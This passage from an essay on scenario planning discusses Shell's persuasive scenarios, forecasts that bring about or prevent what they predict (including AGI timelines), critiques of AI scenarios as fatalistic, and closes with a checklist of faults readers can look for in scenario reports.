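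Scenario work can also have bad effects. Gökmen (2022), in *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, found evidence of several intended benefits but also of undesirable effects on users, and concluded that the method may not suit everyone or every situation. The European Environment Agency's reviewers mention that managers may reject a scenario that contains a threat they can do nothing about. They also describe a Dutch planning project whose members understood its two axes in three contradictory ways. The project produced several publications that treated the axes differently.

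Scenario planning is also weak at anticipating surprises. A 1999 review of 20 studies of American national security found that they mostly projected current worries into the future. The reviewers' own commission, however, warned of terrorist attacks on the scale of those that came two years later.

The studies generally find that taking part can change how people think. The results on forecasting accuracy, covered earlier, are mixed. There is little evidence that whole organisations do better, especially for governments, which seldom have one clear client or a measure as simple as profit.

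The ministry could add to this evidence fairly cheaply by randomly assigning 20 hospitals to two groups of ten. Staff in one group would spend a day on the scenarios, while staff in the other would spend a day discussing their emergency plans without the scenarios. Six months later, the ministry would hold a surprise drill at all 20 hospitals and time how long each took to switch to paper records. Twenty hospitals are too few to detect a small benefit, but the trial could test a consultant's claim of a large one.

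### Scenarios as persuasion

Shell also used its scenarios outside the company. Turnbull describes a report, informally called the Pink Book, which warned that world demand for oil would double by 1985 and recommended that countries waste less energy. In October 1973 Wack and his colleagues visited governments to convince them that a crisis was likely.

Shell wanted its customers to buy less oil because it feared that governments frightened by the shortage would take control of the industry. Saving energy would make the shortage less alarming. Turnbull argues that the company's ideas influenced Edward Heath's government in Britain, and that energy saving later became one of the arguments for privatising the country's energy industries.

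Andersson finds a similar purpose in a scenario exercise that Shell joined in 1967. The exercise produced two main futures. In the "Belle Epoque", trade is free, growth continues and multinational companies dominate the world economy. In the "world of internal contradictions", governments intervene, regulation tightens and the big oil companies decline and die. A manager who saw only these two futures would find it hard to imagine a prosperous country that regulated oil companies strictly.

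A company can do the same with AI by writing one scenario with light regulation and medical breakthroughs and another with strict regulation and mass unemployment. The reader should ask about the missing combinations, such as strict regulation with medical breakthroughs. If the writers can't explain why those two are incompatible, they are probably campaigning for a policy.

Trying to persuade readers can be reasonable, since there is little point in warning people without trying to convince them. It becomes a problem when the writers hide their interests or leave out options that would hurt those interests. In E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*, the academic Anna Zalik points out that Shell's climate scenarios don't consider public ownership of the oil and gas industry. Shell's reluctance to promote its own nationalisation is understandable, but a government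 using its scenarios should add that option.

Shell's choice of subjects has also drawn criticism. In the scenario archive, Andersson found almost no mention before the late 1980s of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels. By 2020, critics quoted by E&E News were complaining that Shell had focused so much on climate change that it missed the threat of a pandemic. No set of scenarios can include every possible shock, so a fairer test is whether Shell had prepared for a sudden collapse in demand, whatever the cause.

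### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can help bring about the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about the steady rise in the number of components on a computer chip. Chip companies then used it as a planning target because they were afraid of falling behind. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

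Forecasts of AGI could work the same way. If investors expect AGI soon, they may supply the money that makes it arrive sooner. A shared timeline can also help governments and researchers coordinate their safety work. But because forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, they may all plan around the same mistake.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose the chance of a major hospital attack is 60 percent if nobody issues a warning, and every 10 points in the published forecast prompt enough repairs to cut the risk by 5 points. A forecast of 60 percent would reduce the risk to 30 percent, and critics would call it alarmist. A forecast of 40 percent would reduce the risk to 40 percent, so it is the only figure that stays correct after publication. The minister still needs the 60 percent figure to judge whether the repairs are worth paying for. The forecasters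 should therefore publish both numbers and state the assumption behind each.

If there is no attack, the audit office still has to decide whether the warning worked or was a false alarm. It could check whether hospitals repaired their software because of the forecast, and whether attackers succeeded more often against hospitals that didn't.

### Do AI scenarios make choices look inevitable?

*The Stories We Govern By* criticises popular accounts for making AI's path look predetermined. It bases this criticism on texts from three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised people. Each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the writer's solution.

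One text from each camp is a small sample, and the researchers say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. The word "unless" also weakens the charge of fatalism, because it makes the prediction conditional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to be able to halt AI development, which would be pointless if nobody could change the outcome.

The criticism fits better when a scenario describes a decision without mentioning who made it. "By 2031 AI replaces most hospital receptionists" makes the change sound like something nobody controls. "By 2031 most hospital boards dismiss their receptionists, and the health ministry lets them" describes the same event but identifies two groups who could have chosen differently.

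Scenario writers can reply that everyone plans on assumptions about the future, and that people can argue with assumptions only if somebody states them. A minister's vague feeling that AI will progress slowly is much harder to correct than a written assumption. Sarma and colleagues suggest that much of the value of AI forecasting may lie in making hidden assumptions visible. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), for example, published its drivers and exclusions, so a reader can count the remaining combinations, find the contradictions and object to the political guesses.

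This reply is convincing only if the assumptions are public while there is still time to change the decision. Historians can now study Shell's scenarios in an archive in Oxford, but the governments that Wack visited in 1973 had to respond to his case within weeks. Critics also need time and money to check the assumptions. A ministry that commissions scenarios could pay an outside group, preferably one that dislikes the expected conclusion, to write a response, and could publish it in the same report as the scenarios.

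### A checklist for readers

Most of these faults are visible within an hour, even to a reader who knows little about the technology.

| Question | Fault to look for |
|---|---|
| Which decision should the report help with? | It names no decision-maker and no date by which anyone has to choose. |
| Could the technology fail to arrive? | It arrives on time in every scenario, as in the eight nanofactory stories. |
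| Do the main terms keep the same meaning? | One driver has two definitions, like the American lead over China in CFG's study. |
| What did the writers leave out? | The report lists the chosen scenarios but not the rejected combinations or the reasons for rejecting them. |
| Who makes each thing happen? | Jobs disappear and laws change without anybody deciding anything. |
| Can people push back? | Voters, courts and unions never react, or react only when the plot needs them. |
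| Does the writers' favourite policy ever fail? | Every pleasant future includes it and every grim one lacks it. |
| Do the dates and numbers agree? | The same event seems to happen in two different years. |
| How likely do the writers think each scenario is? | They call one "business as usual" but won't give or defend a probability. |
| Who checked the final version? | The reviewers come from the writers' own circle, or saw only an early draft. |
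| What should readers watch for? | The signposts have no dates, thresholds or named person to check them. |
| How do the writers know that the exercise helped? | The only evidence is praise from people who took part. |
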